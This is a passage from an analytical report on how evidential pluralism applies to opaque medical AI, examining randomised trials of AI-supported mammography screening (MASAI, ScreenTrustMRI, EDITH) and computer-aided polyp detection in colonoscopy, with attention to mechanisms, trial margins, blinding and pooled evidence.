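According to *Evidential Pluralism in Medicine* (Wilde 2021), Donald Gillies answers with a modified version of the thesis, in which researchers must establish the correlation but the mechanism need only be plausible, meaning that general background knowledge supports it. By 1976 people knew that cigarette smoke contained many chemicals, that some of them were likely to reach the lungs, and that certain chemicals could start tumours. This knowledge gave the mechanism substantial support, though nobody had confirmed the particular steps.

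Gillies's version fits the history better, but it weakens the argument from explanation. If a causal claim explains an illness by pointing to a real mechanism, a merely plausible mechanism seems insufficient. Wilde proposes a compromise in which researchers can establish a cause when a mechanism is only plausible, and in doing so they also establish that a mechanism exists, because causes normally work through mechanisms. This may seem to produce evidence of a mechanism without any further research, but Wilde replies that established theories often go beyond the evidence that first supported them.

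The compromise is workable for AI. A hospital would need a good trial and a plausible explanation of how the tool could help, and for most screening tools that explanation is easy to give.

### Mechanisms that misled doctors

Other critics think paying more attention to mechanisms is dangerous. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) discusses two of the worst cases. Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because babies on their backs seemed more likely to choke on vomit. Researchers who compared sleeping positions eventually found that tens of thousands of babies had died because of this advice. Doctors also gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats seemed more likely to die suddenly. A randomised trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

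Wilde identifies two problems with this kind of reasoning. People may stop investigating once they have a neat explanation, and even a true explanation is usually incomplete, because a treatment may set off other processes that cancel its benefit. Defenders of EBM+ reply that nobody had carefully examined the evidence for these mechanisms, and that the thesis requires evidence of correlation as well as mechanism. A trial would measure the net effect of all the processes, including unknown ones.

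That is a fair answer to the charge that the thesis would have endorsed those treatments, but reviewers may still be too generous to a mechanism they find appealing. Bennett Holman argues that drug companies' influence largely explains why the heart drugs were judged by their effect on heart rhythm. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) defends evidential pluralism against the charge that it is especially prone to bias. The same risk arises with AI, because reviewers could easily take a heat map centred on a tumour as evidence that a network recognises tumours.

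### The care pathway and the network inside it

Little work seems to apply the thesis to machine learning. *Evidential Pluralism and Explainable AI* (Williamson 2021) connects the two in a two-page note. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski 2026) applies medicine's standards of evidence to AI but mentions evidential pluralism only in a footnote. The application to breast screening below is this report's own analysis.

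The causal claim in a screening trial is usually that care with the software leads to better outcomes than care without it. The mechanism behind such an effect is the care pathway, from the image through the radiologist's decision to the patient's treatment. Parkkinen and colleagues allow for such mechanisms, which can be social as well as biological and can include technological parts.

| Step in the care pathway | Evidence about the step |
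|---|---|
| From image to score | Scores for stored images with known diagnoses |
| From score to decision | Records of who read each image and whom they recalled |
| From recall to diagnosis | Biopsies and pathologists' reports |
| From diagnosis to better health | Treatment trials and long follow-up |

The model's internal mechanism is involved only in the first step. People can observe most of the later steps, and often know them in more detail than they know how a drug acts in the body. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that a drug's action can involve millions of entities and activities, so in practice it may be as opaque as a neural network.

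A trial can itself provide evidence about these steps. Parkkinen and colleagues consider a clinical study mechanistic if it measures something on the path between treatment and final outcome. A screening trial that measures recalls and detected cancers is therefore also a study of the mechanism by which AI reading might prevent deaths.

### Does anyone have to open the network?

As the thesis is worded, the answer is no. Researchers need to establish that a mechanism exists, and for the first step in the table they can do so without examining the program's internal workings. If a program receives only an image file, and its scores are reliably higher for women with cancer in large sets of new images, the file must contain information about cancer. The program's arithmetic then turns that information into a score.

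Even a model that relies on a shortcut could meet this requirement. Suppose a hospital examines women at high risk on one particular machine, and a network has learned to give higher scores to images from that machine. Radiologists look more closely at those women's images and find more cancers early. If the women benefit, using the software caused the benefit, but through a mechanism that nobody would have wanted. The causal claim is true at that hospital but would probably become false if the hospital replaced the machine.

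Parkkinen and colleagues insist that a mechanism must account for the size of a correlation, which means it must operate in enough people to explain the difference between the groups. Researchers can often check this from the care pathway, without opening the network. If a trial had 20 fewer interval cancers in the AI group and the scores explained the difference, there should be roughly 20 women whose cancers radiologists found at screening because a score or a mark prompted another look. If the records suggested only five such women, most of the difference would need another explanation, such as chance, or radiologists reading more carefully because they knew AI was in use. Knowing the network's features would not settle which explanation was right.

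Williamson's high standard for "establish" provides a better argument. Researchers can hardly be confident that later evidence won't overturn a claim if they don't know what the model responds to. If the model turned out to rely on a shortcut, women in the trial would still have benefited, but the discovery would undermine the general claim that care with the tool helps women. For that general claim, EBM+ reviewers would want evidence that the mechanism is similar in other hospitals, and the features the model uses might then matter a great deal.

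Understanding the mechanism can also matter after researchers have established an average benefit. The HIV drug abacavir was licensed in the US in 1998, but about 5% of patients had a severe, sometimes life-threatening reaction to it, and doctors could not predict which ones. In 2002 researchers who had noticed similarities with the mechanisms of other drug reactions found that only people with a particular gene variant were at risk. Doctors now test for the variant before prescribing the drug. Knowing which features a network relies on might help a hospital identify the women whose cancers the network tends to miss. This is a strong reason to investigate opaque models, but doctors did not need to know about the gene to establish that abacavir worked against HIV.

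The thesis applies less clearly to non-inferiority trials. MASAI did not establish that AI reading changed the number of interval cancers, so there is no established difference for a mechanism to explain. But the totals could be similar because two effects cancel out. The software might help radiologists find some cancers they would have missed, while others are missed because low-scoring mammograms no longer get a second reader. Which women are better or worse off would then depend partly on what the network responds to.

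So the thesis supports the Explanation View less than one might expect, but it does give a reason to examine the whole care pathway, including the steps that are not opaque. The heart drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, as doctors intended, but doctors wrongly assumed that patients would live longer as a result. An AI tool could likewise help radiologists find more cancers without making women any healthier, and even a complete account of the network's features would not reveal that.

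## Randomised trials in breast cancer screening

The researchers who ran MASAI, the Swedish trial described earlier, chose the interval cancer rate as their primary endpoint because interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers that radiologists find at screening. They did not want to judge AI reading only by the number of cancers it found. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, reported in November 2026, but its researchers randomised an MRI scan and used AI only to select participants. The UK's much larger EDITH trial began recruiting that month.

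### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about 2,300 extra readings for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång's team wanted to use AI to decide which women needed a second reader.

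The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to reading with Transpara or to ordinary double reading without it. In the Transpara group, only examinations with a score of 10 got a second reader. Readers could call up marks on suspicious areas only for scores of 8 to 10, about 30% of examinations, because the researchers worried that marks on more images would disturb the reading and cause false alarms. The worklist also flagged the examinations with the highest 1% of scores. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

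Some proposed designs hide the score until a consensus meeting, so that radiologists don't defer to the software. Lång and her colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists from the start. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer was rare among low-scoring examinations, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew that it was common among examinations that scored 10. For this to work, radiologists had to believe that the scores tracked the risk of cancer, but didn't have to know what the scores were based on.

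### Less reading and more cancers

Reading most mammograms only once could have led radiologists to miss cancers, so the researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled. They could have stopped the trial if radiologists in the AI group were finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5. In 2023 they reported 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the double-reading group. Radiologists had done 46,345 readings for the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 for the other. The researchers did not time the readings, but at 50 readings an hour the difference would be about 4.6 months of work for one radiologist.

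The safety analysis also breaks down the AI group's cancers by score.

| Score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Whatever the software responds to in these images, its scores separate women with very different chances of having a cancer that a radiologist will find. But the table may overstate how well the scores predict cancer, because the radiologists saw them. Only one radiologist read each examination with a score of 3, and that radiologist had reason to expect no cancer. Only follow-up could reveal the cancers that readers had missed.

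In 2025 Hernström and colleagues reported results for the whole trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the double-reading group, or 29% more per woman screened, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%. They recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the double-reading group, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Using AI still reduced the reading workload by 44.2%.

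Most of the additional cancers were invasive (270 in the AI group against 217 in the control group), and these were mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had more in situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue (68 against 45). Some in situ cancers would never harm the woman, so the increase raises the possibility of overdiagnosis, although the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase.

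### The primary result

Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results in January 2026, after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had set the non-inferiority margin at 20% by weighing additional interval cancers against the reduction in reading workload. AI-supported reading met this margin, with an interval cancer rate ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

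*The Lancet*'s press release, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), made the stronger claim that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The 12% is the gap between 0.88 and 1. The trial's data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If the two ways of reading were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about 41% of such trials (p = 0.41).

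The researchers had listed superiority as a secondary hypothesis from the start, so it was legitimate to look for a reduction, but they didn't establish one. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes them as acknowledging that the study "was not powered to show superiority", meaning that it had too few women to detect a modest improvement reliably.

The press release also reports that the AI group had 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, 21% fewer large ones and 27% fewer of the aggressive subtypes. Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive. The largest difference is in aggressive subtypes, with 43 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group. The usual calculation gives a confidence interval of about 0.49 to 1.08 for that ratio, so even this difference could reasonably be due to chance. All three counts are lower in the AI group, but this agreement is weaker evidence than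 it would be if the counts were independent, because many of the same women appear in all three.

The trial only narrowly showed non-inferiority. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper limit of the confidence interval would have been about 1.21, which was too high. With 88 in each group, the confidence interval would have run from roughly 0.74 to 1.34, and the trial would clearly have failed to show non-inferiority even though the two groups had done equally well. Because there were so few interval cancers, the trial could show that the AI group was not much worse than the comparison group only if the AI group did somewhat better.

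The margin is also fairly generous. A 20% increase over the rate in the double-reading group would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. A health service with too few radiologists to read every mammogram twice might accept that risk. A service that would tolerate an increase of only 10% can't rely on MASAI to rule out a larger one.

The improvement in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031), but it comes mainly from radiologists finding more cancers at screening and only partly from fewer interval cancers. Radiologists found 338 of the 420 known cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. A health service that cares about sensitivity therefore needs to know how many of the extra cancers were worth finding early.

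### How much MASAI can settle

Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, and that they did not record race or ethnicity. A single unit in Malmö read the images from all four screening sites. In the safety analysis, 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years were allowed to read examinations alone. A clinic with less experienced staff might not do as well when it drops the second reader.

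Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, raised many of the same limitations in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). He was still enthusiastic about the trial, particularly its size and its use of AI in ordinary screening. He also made the press office's mistake of treating the 12% as a real and clinically relevant reduction.

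Miranda Gómez suggested that the benefit probably comes from the software identifying subtle lesions that are hard for the human eye to see. The trial did not test this explanation. Radiologists might have found the same cancers because a score of 10 made them look longer at abnormalities they could already see. Both explanations fit the trial's results, and a hospital deciding whether to adopt the whole package may not need to know which is right.

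A bigger gap concerns whether having one reader instead of two harmed the women with low scores. Ideally, researchers would compare their interval cancers with those of women in the comparison group who had two readers but would have scored equally low. This was impossible at the time of the safety analysis because nobody had run the software on the comparison group's images.

Researchers could still compare interval cancers among low-scoring women in the two groups, since the score depends on the image and not on who reads it. The low-scoring women in each group should therefore be similar, just as the full groups are. The estimate would be rough because interval cancers are so rare at low scores, but it would help to show whether gains among high-scoring women had offset losses among the others in the overall result. Researchers could make this comparison without understanding the network.

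### A trial of MRI, with AI choosing the women

Some cancers are hard to see on a mammogram however many people read it. MRI is more sensitive but takes too many resources to offer everyone. In ScreenTrustMRI, researchers at the Karolinska Institute and its university hospital in Stockholm used AI to decide who might benefit most from an MRI. Their tool, AISmartDensity, scores the risk that a woman with a normal mammogram has a cancer the mammogram did not show. According to AuntMinnie, the tool combines three models, one of which assesses a woman's underlying risk.

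Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that the tool scored 59,810 women with normal mammograms and classified 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the study and were randomly assigned either to be offered an MRI scan or to continue with ordinary screening.

The researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted how many had an "early detection failure", meaning an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that there were 4.8 failures per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly 3 women with MRI and 17 without. The difference is large, but with so few cases its exact size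 is uncertain.

The trial shows that MRI reduces early detection failures among women whom this AI tool rates as high-risk. It does not prove that the AI works, because every woman in both groups had a high score, so the AI cannot account for the difference between them. If the researchers had chosen participants at random instead of by AI score, they might also have found that MRI helped, though probably much less. *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* describes a British trial that similarly randomised women with dense breasts, which make mammograms harder to read, to extra imaging or ordinary care. That trial tested the extra imaging, not the use of breast density to select women for it.

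The evidence for the AI comes from women outside the randomised comparison. Among those the tool rated low-risk, just under 3 per 1,000 had an early detection failure, about a ninth of the rate in the high-risk group without MRI. Even a perfect scan could therefore have prevented failures in fewer than 3 per 1,000 low-risk women, whereas MRI prevented them in about 21 per 1,000 high-risk women in the trial.

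This is good evidence that the tool selects the right women, although fewer than a third of the high-risk women took part, and those who did may differ from the rest. The tool predicts that women with high scores are more likely to have a hidden cancer, and researchers can check that prediction by following women up, without randomising them. They needed randomisation to test whether a scan changes what happens to a woman.

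A hospital would also want to know whether AI selects women better than the alternatives. ESMO's *AI-Based Score as a Selection Tool for Supplemental MRI After Negative Mammography* (2024) reports that, in the trial's interim results, selection by AI was around four times as efficient at finding cancers as the next-best approaches, which used breast density and established risk measures. Hall also reports the researchers' comparison with DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. The difference is suggestive, but the two trials recruited different women in different programmes. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning women to selection by AI or by density, offering the same number of scans in each group, and counting interval cancers among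 everyone who entered, including those not selected.

ScreenTrustMRI also requires less trust in an opaque score than MASAI does. A woman who wrongly gets a low score from AISmartDensity has the screening she would have had anyway, while one who wrongly gets a high score has an unnecessary scan and perhaps a false alarm. In MASAI, a wrongly low score could deprive a woman of the second reader who would have seen her cancer. A hospital could reasonably accept weaker evidence for an opaque tool that only adds care than for one that also removes some, provided it can afford the scans.

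The researchers say they need longer follow-up to find out whether earlier detection reduces deaths, and that the cost still needs study. AISmartDensity remains a research tool without regulatory approval for clinical use.

### EDITH

The NHS has begun recruiting for a trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening, the largest study of its kind according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the trial started in Cambridgeshire and that the NHS will change its screening only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice.

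*Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), an entry in the public trial registry ISRCTN, gives the fullest account of the design. The researchers plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and to randomise clinic days instead of individuals, so all women who attend a centre on a given day have the same kind of reading. Women at the same clinic may resemble each other in ways that affect the results, and the analysis will allow for this.

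The trial has three groups of equal size. In the first, two experts read each mammogram as usual. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI sorts the examinations, much as in MASAI, and one expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer while two read the others. If the readings differ on whether to recall a woman, a further expert or a panel decides. In the third group, examinations with very high AI scores always go to this stage. Comparing each AI group with ordinary reading should help the NHS choose between the two ways of using the software, which MASAI could not do.

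EDITH also covers five AI tools, according to BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. The researchers will randomly assign one tool to each centre. With only about six centres per tool, it will be hard to separate differences between tools from differences between centres. Towards the end, the researchers will therefore also run the competing tools on stored mammograms from the trial. They plan to report accuracy by ethnicity, age, breast density and socioeconomic status.

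Women learn about the trial from their invitation letter and take part unless they opt out. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells them that the AI has proved as accurate as a human expert and may lead to more recalls. It does not explain how the software reaches its results. In effect, women are asked to accept the software on the grounds that the Validation View recommends.

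The two primary endpoints are the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. For recalls, the AI groups pass if they have no more than 2 extra per 1,000 women. For cancers, the registry entry's null hypothesis is a difference of less than 1 per 1,000 women, a threshold based on MASAI's early results, whereas researchers usually try to rule out a difference of zero. Taken literally, this means AI-assisted reading could find more cancers than double reading and still fail the test.

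Interval cancers are only a secondary endpoint in EDITH, which is a pity given how narrowly MASAI met its margin. But EDITH's size should make its comparison of interval cancer rates much more precise than MASAI's. If interval cancers were as common as in MASAI's double-reading group, each of EDITH's groups would have nearly 390. Before allowing for the grouping by clinic day, two equally good methods would then typically give a confidence interval for the ratio of their rates of about 0.87 to 1.15, narrow enough to rule out a 20% increase.

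The researchers planned to enrol women until November 2028 and to analyse the primary endpoints before counting the interval cancers. The final analysis requires a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up, which the last women to join will reach in late 2031 at the earliest. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

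## Randomised trials of polyp detection in colonoscopy

Dozens of randomised trials have tested AI-supported colonoscopy, while only one trial of AI-supported mammogram reading has results. Foroutan, Sultan and colleagues, who work on clinical guidelines, call this use of AI the most researched in medicine. It is therefore a good example for examining what repeated trials add to the case for trusting an opaque tool.

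### What the software does

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist pushes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing it back. She removes the polyps she finds because some, mainly adenomas, can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software uses a neural network to mark suspected polyps in the live video. One product, aetherAI Endo, draws a blue box on a second monitor and makes a sound. The endoscopist looks at the spot and decides whether to remove anything, and a pathologist then examines any tissue removed.

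Endoscopists miss some polyps that are visible on the screen and others that the camera never shows, such as those behind a fold of the bowel. Developers designed CADe to detect the visible ones, as Xu (2026) explains in *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size*, and it can't mark the hidden ones.

### Parallel groups and tandem examinations

Most trials randomly assign each patient to colonoscopy with or without computer-aided detection (CADe) and compare the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. A patient with one adenoma counts the same as a patient with ten, so many trials also report the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy.

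Neither measure shows how many adenomas the endoscopist missed. Tandem trials estimate this by examining each patient twice in a row, once with CADe and once without, in random order. The miss rate is the number of adenomas found only in the second examination, divided by the total found across both. *Deep Learning Computer-aided Polyp Detection Reduces Adenoma Miss Rate* (2021) describes a US tandem trial. According to The Hospitalist's *Augment, but not replace*, the same endoscopist did both examinations on each of 223 patients, and the miss rate was 20.1% when CADe came first and 31.3% when it came second.

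Such figures probably exaggerate the relative benefit of CADe, because the second examination after CADe is done without it and so finds a smaller share of the missed adenomas. Suppose there are 100 adenomas, and endoscopists find 70% of those present without CADe and 80% with it. If they start without CADe, they find 70 and then 24 of the remaining 30, for a measured miss rate of 24/94, or 26%. If they start with CADe, they find 80 and then 14 of the remaining 20, for a measured miss rate of 14/94, or 15%. CADe appears to reduce misses by 42%, but the true reduction is a third, from 30 to 20. Both measured rates are also too low, because some adenomas go undetected in both examinations.

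### An endoscopist who knows

Researchers can't easily blind the endoscopist, because the intervention is a mark on the endoscopist's screen. They can blind the pathologists, but pathologists see only what the endoscopist removed. An endoscopist who expects the software to help may search harder when it is on, and researchers would then attribute the extra adenomas to the software.

*Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026), a review for the UK's health technology assessor, NICE, raises the related concern that endoscopists may work differently because they know researchers are watching. If this makes them more careful in both groups, the trial could understate what CADe would add in routine practice.

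A few researchers have found ways to blind endoscopists anyway. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which a second observer watched the CADe output while the endoscopist could not see it. The software increased the adenoma detection rate by only 1.1%, far less than in most trials. Perhaps much of the usual gain comes from endoscopists' behaviour, or an endoscopist with an observer beside her leaves little for the software to find. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* lists a trial described as double-blind in which the detection rate was 34% with CADe and 28% without it. Knowing that the software is on may account for some of the benefit, but probably not all of it.

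### The pooled results

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 randomised trials covering 36,201 cases. The table gives its main results, with the miss rate as Spadaccini and colleagues report it.

| Outcome | With CADe | Without CADe | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 44.7% | 36.7% | Ratio 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) |
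| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.98 | 0.78 | Difference 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28) |
| Adenomas missed, in tandem trials | 16.1% | 35.3% | Ratio 0.47 (0.36 to 0.60) |
| Patients with advanced neoplasia found | 12.7% | 11.5% | Ratio 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) |
| Advanced neoplasias per colonoscopy | 0.16 | 0.15 | Difference 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.02) |

The 44.7% seems to be an error, since the review reports 7,098 of 16,253 patients, which is 43.7%. The difference hardly affects the finding. The ratio of 1.21 combines the comparisons made within each trial, rather than dividing one overall percentage by the other, so that patients in one country are not compared with patients in another.

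Advanced neoplasia means cancers and advanced adenomas. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026) defines advanced adenomas as those that are at least 10 mm across or have certain worrying features under the microscope. By the raw counts, endoscopists using CADe found an adenoma in about one more patient in every 14, but advanced neoplasia in only about one more in every 80. That smaller gain is uncertain, because the number of advanced neoplasias per colonoscopy barely differed. Endoscopists using CADe also removed almost two more harmless polyps per ten colonoscopies.

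Endoscopists using CADe also spent about half a minute longer withdrawing the camera, which may have helped them find more polyps, though they presumably spent some of that time inspecting the areas it marked. The American Gastroenterological Association considered these 44 trials for its 2025 guideline. Patient Care Online's *AGA* (2025) reports that the guideline left open whether hospitals should use CADe routinely.

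### Hospitals that already find most adenomas

Endoscopists who miss few polyps have less to gain from the software. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested aetherAI Endo at four Taiwanese hospitals that had found adenomas in 51% to 71% of colonoscopies in the national screening programme. Almost two thirds of the 1,356 patients analysed were having a colonoscopy because a stool test had found traces of blood, a sign that adenomas are more likely. The detection rate was 58.5% with CADe and 53.3% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.1 to 10.5 percentage points, so the trial established non-inferiority but not superiority.

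Non-inferiority was a weak test because the margin was 10 percentage points, which is wide for a tool meant to raise detection. A hospital also has little reason to buy CADe just because it is no worse, since, unlike the software in MASAI, it saved no work and made examinations slightly longer. The researchers also planned to test for superiority, but they chose a sample size to detect a gain of 8.4 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

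Among patients with a positive stool test, the detection rate was 65.3% with CADe and 57.4% without it, a statistically significant difference. Among all other patients, it was about 46% with or without CADe. Chance could explain the difference between these two effects, since a rough calculation from the researchers' figures gives p = 0.12. The researchers rightly treat this subgroup analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't establish that the software helps only after a positive stool test.

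The detection rate also does not capture the increase in the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy. Across the whole trial, endoscopists found 1.41 adenomas per colonoscopy with CADe and 1.20 without it. About three quarters of the increase came from adenomas 5 mm or smaller, and the number of advanced adenomas was almost the same in both groups.

### Why "CADe works" is not one claim

Each company trains its own network on its own data, so a pooled result for CADe is an average over different tools. Downes and colleagues analysed eight products separately and found no statistically significant gain in the adenoma detection rate for two of them, Argus and Discovery. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, which covers the Discovery trial, reports a rate of 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it.

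Xu found no trials that compared two products directly. Reviewers instead use network meta-analysis, which compares products indirectly, using the ordinary colonoscopies in each trial as a common reference. If one product raises the detection rate by a factor of 1.26 and another by 1.15, the rate with the first appears to be about 1.10 times the rate with the second (1.26/1.15). The comparison is fair only if the two sets of trials had similar patients and endoscopists.

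Two such reviews from 2026 found different products effective. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) covered 48 trials of 16 products. Ten products significantly increased the adenoma detection rate, including ENDO-AID (ratio 1.26), CAD EYE (1.18) and GI Genius (1.15), but the estimates overlapped too much to show which was best. *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection systems for adenomas during colonoscopy* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) included only 21 trials, partly because it excluded those that used extra devices or image enhancement. The ratio for ENDO-AID was almost the same, at 1.27, but the results for CAD EYE and GI Genius were not significant.

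Much of this disagreement may reflect the smaller number of trials, since a non-significant result doesn't show that a product is ineffective. The reviews also differ on sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, easily overlooked polyps that can become cancer. Shinozaki and colleagues found significant gains for ENDO-AID and GI Genius, but neither Fan and colleagues nor Downes and colleagues found significant gains for any product.

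Rankings can also mislead because a product can get a high ratio if its trial took place where endoscopists found few adenomas, whether they missed many or the patients had few to find. Xu cites two earlier network meta-analyses that ranked EndoAngel first. In the first EndoAngel trial that Shinozaki and colleagues list, endoscopists found adenomas in 58 of 355 patients (16%) with the software and 27 of 349 (8%) without it. The detection rate more than doubled, but even 16% is lower than the rate endoscopists achieved without AI in nearly all the other trials.

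The ratio of detection rates with and without the software can't carry over to every hospital. Shinozaki and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.75 for a product called AQCS, from a trial in which endoscopists without the software found adenomas in about 17% of patients. When the reviewers applied that ratio to a hospital with a detection rate of 50%, they got a predicted rate of 87.5% and an upper limit of 124%, which is impossible.

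Reviewers disagree about how much the benefit of CADe depends on detection rates without it. Spadaccini and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 trials that attributed much of the variation in benefit to differences in colonoscopy quality, including those baseline rates. Maida and Vitello (2026), in *Comparative Efficacy Of Different Computer-Aided Detection Products in Colonoscopy*, found no association between baseline rates and the size of the benefit. They attribute differences in benefit to the products and want regulators and hospitals to judge each system separately, though they rate some of their evidence as low-certainty.

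Results vary even for a single product. GI Genius raised the detection rate from 40% to 55% in an early Italian trial. A later Spanish trial enrolled 3,213 participants, all with a positive stool test. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* reports that this trial found no significant difference in adenoma detection, and advanced neoplasia rates of 34.8% with CADe and 34.6% without it. Whether CADe works therefore depends on the product, the patients, the endoscopists and which polyps are counted. NICE also distinguishes between products. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* names six that the NHS can use while collecting more data, and limits the others to research.

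### What dozens of trials add

According to Spadaccini and colleagues, 40 of the 44 trials in the 2024 review favoured CADe. If the software made no difference and the trials were unbiased, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be about one in 100 million, the same as getting at least 40 heads in 44 coin tosses. Unpublished failures could make the record look better than it is, but there would have to be a great many of them to explain this result.

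Repeating trials in different places also helps with a problem specific to opaque models. One large trial can't rule out that a network relies on a shortcut peculiar to the participating hospitals, such as the look of images from their endoscopes. Shinozaki and colleagues list 12 trials of CAD EYE and 11 of GI Genius, in Europe, Asia and North America. Most of these trials favoured the software, which is evidence that the features these two networks use are not confined to one hospital, even though nobody can list them.

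This evidence doesn't transfer easily to other products. Twenty trials of aspirin all test the same molecule, but trials of CADe test different products, and a competitor's network may have learned different features from GI Genius's. Eleven of the 16 CADe products had only one or two trials each. Among trials with more than one centre, Shinozaki and colleagues found a significant gain only for GI Genius.

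With many trials, researchers can also estimate how much the effect varies between them. For polyps of up to 5 mm, Xu found a modest average gain of 0.21 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.35. The prediction interval, the range expected for the true effect in a new trial, ran from −1.12 to 1.54. So even if the average benefit is real, a hospital can't know from these results whether to expect one itself.

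Patterns that recur across trials provide some evidence of how CADe improves detection in practice. In a tandem trial that The Hospitalist covered, the miss rate for adenomas of up to 5 mm was 15.9% when the AI-assisted examination came first and 35.8% when it came second, but there was no clear difference for larger ones. Xu and the Taiwanese researchers also found that the benefit was concentrated in tiny lesions, as one would expect if CADe mainly draws attention to visible lesions that are easy to overlook. Other trials combined CADe with a ring of flexible arms that flattens the folds of the bowel. *Integration of Endocuff‐Assisted and Computer‐Aided Colonoscopy* reports that adding the ring raised the adenoma detection rate by a further 13%, which fits the idea that the camera's view limits what the software can detect.

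Pooling trials does not remove a bias that all of them share. If endoscopists find adenomas in two more patients per 100 because they know CADe is on, pooling 44 unblinded trials keeps that excess in the estimate and only narrows the confidence interval. Trials may also share financial interests. In 29 of the 48 trials that Shinozaki and colleagues reviewed, at least one author had a connection with a manufacturer, ranging from joint development to the loan of equipment. Without those trials, only CAD EYE and GI Genius still had significant gains, although dropping so many trials would by itself have made significance harder to reach.

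The trials also share the same endpoints, which are counts of polyps and adenomas. Downes and colleagues found no data on interval cancers or deaths for any of the products they reviewed.

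## Whether finding more disease helps patients

Radiologists in MASAI found more cancers with AI, and endoscopists usually find more adenomas with CADe. Finding more disease helps patients only if earlier treatment works better than later treatment, or if removing an adenoma prevents a cancer. Counts of disease cannot establish either, because of lead time and overdiagnosis.

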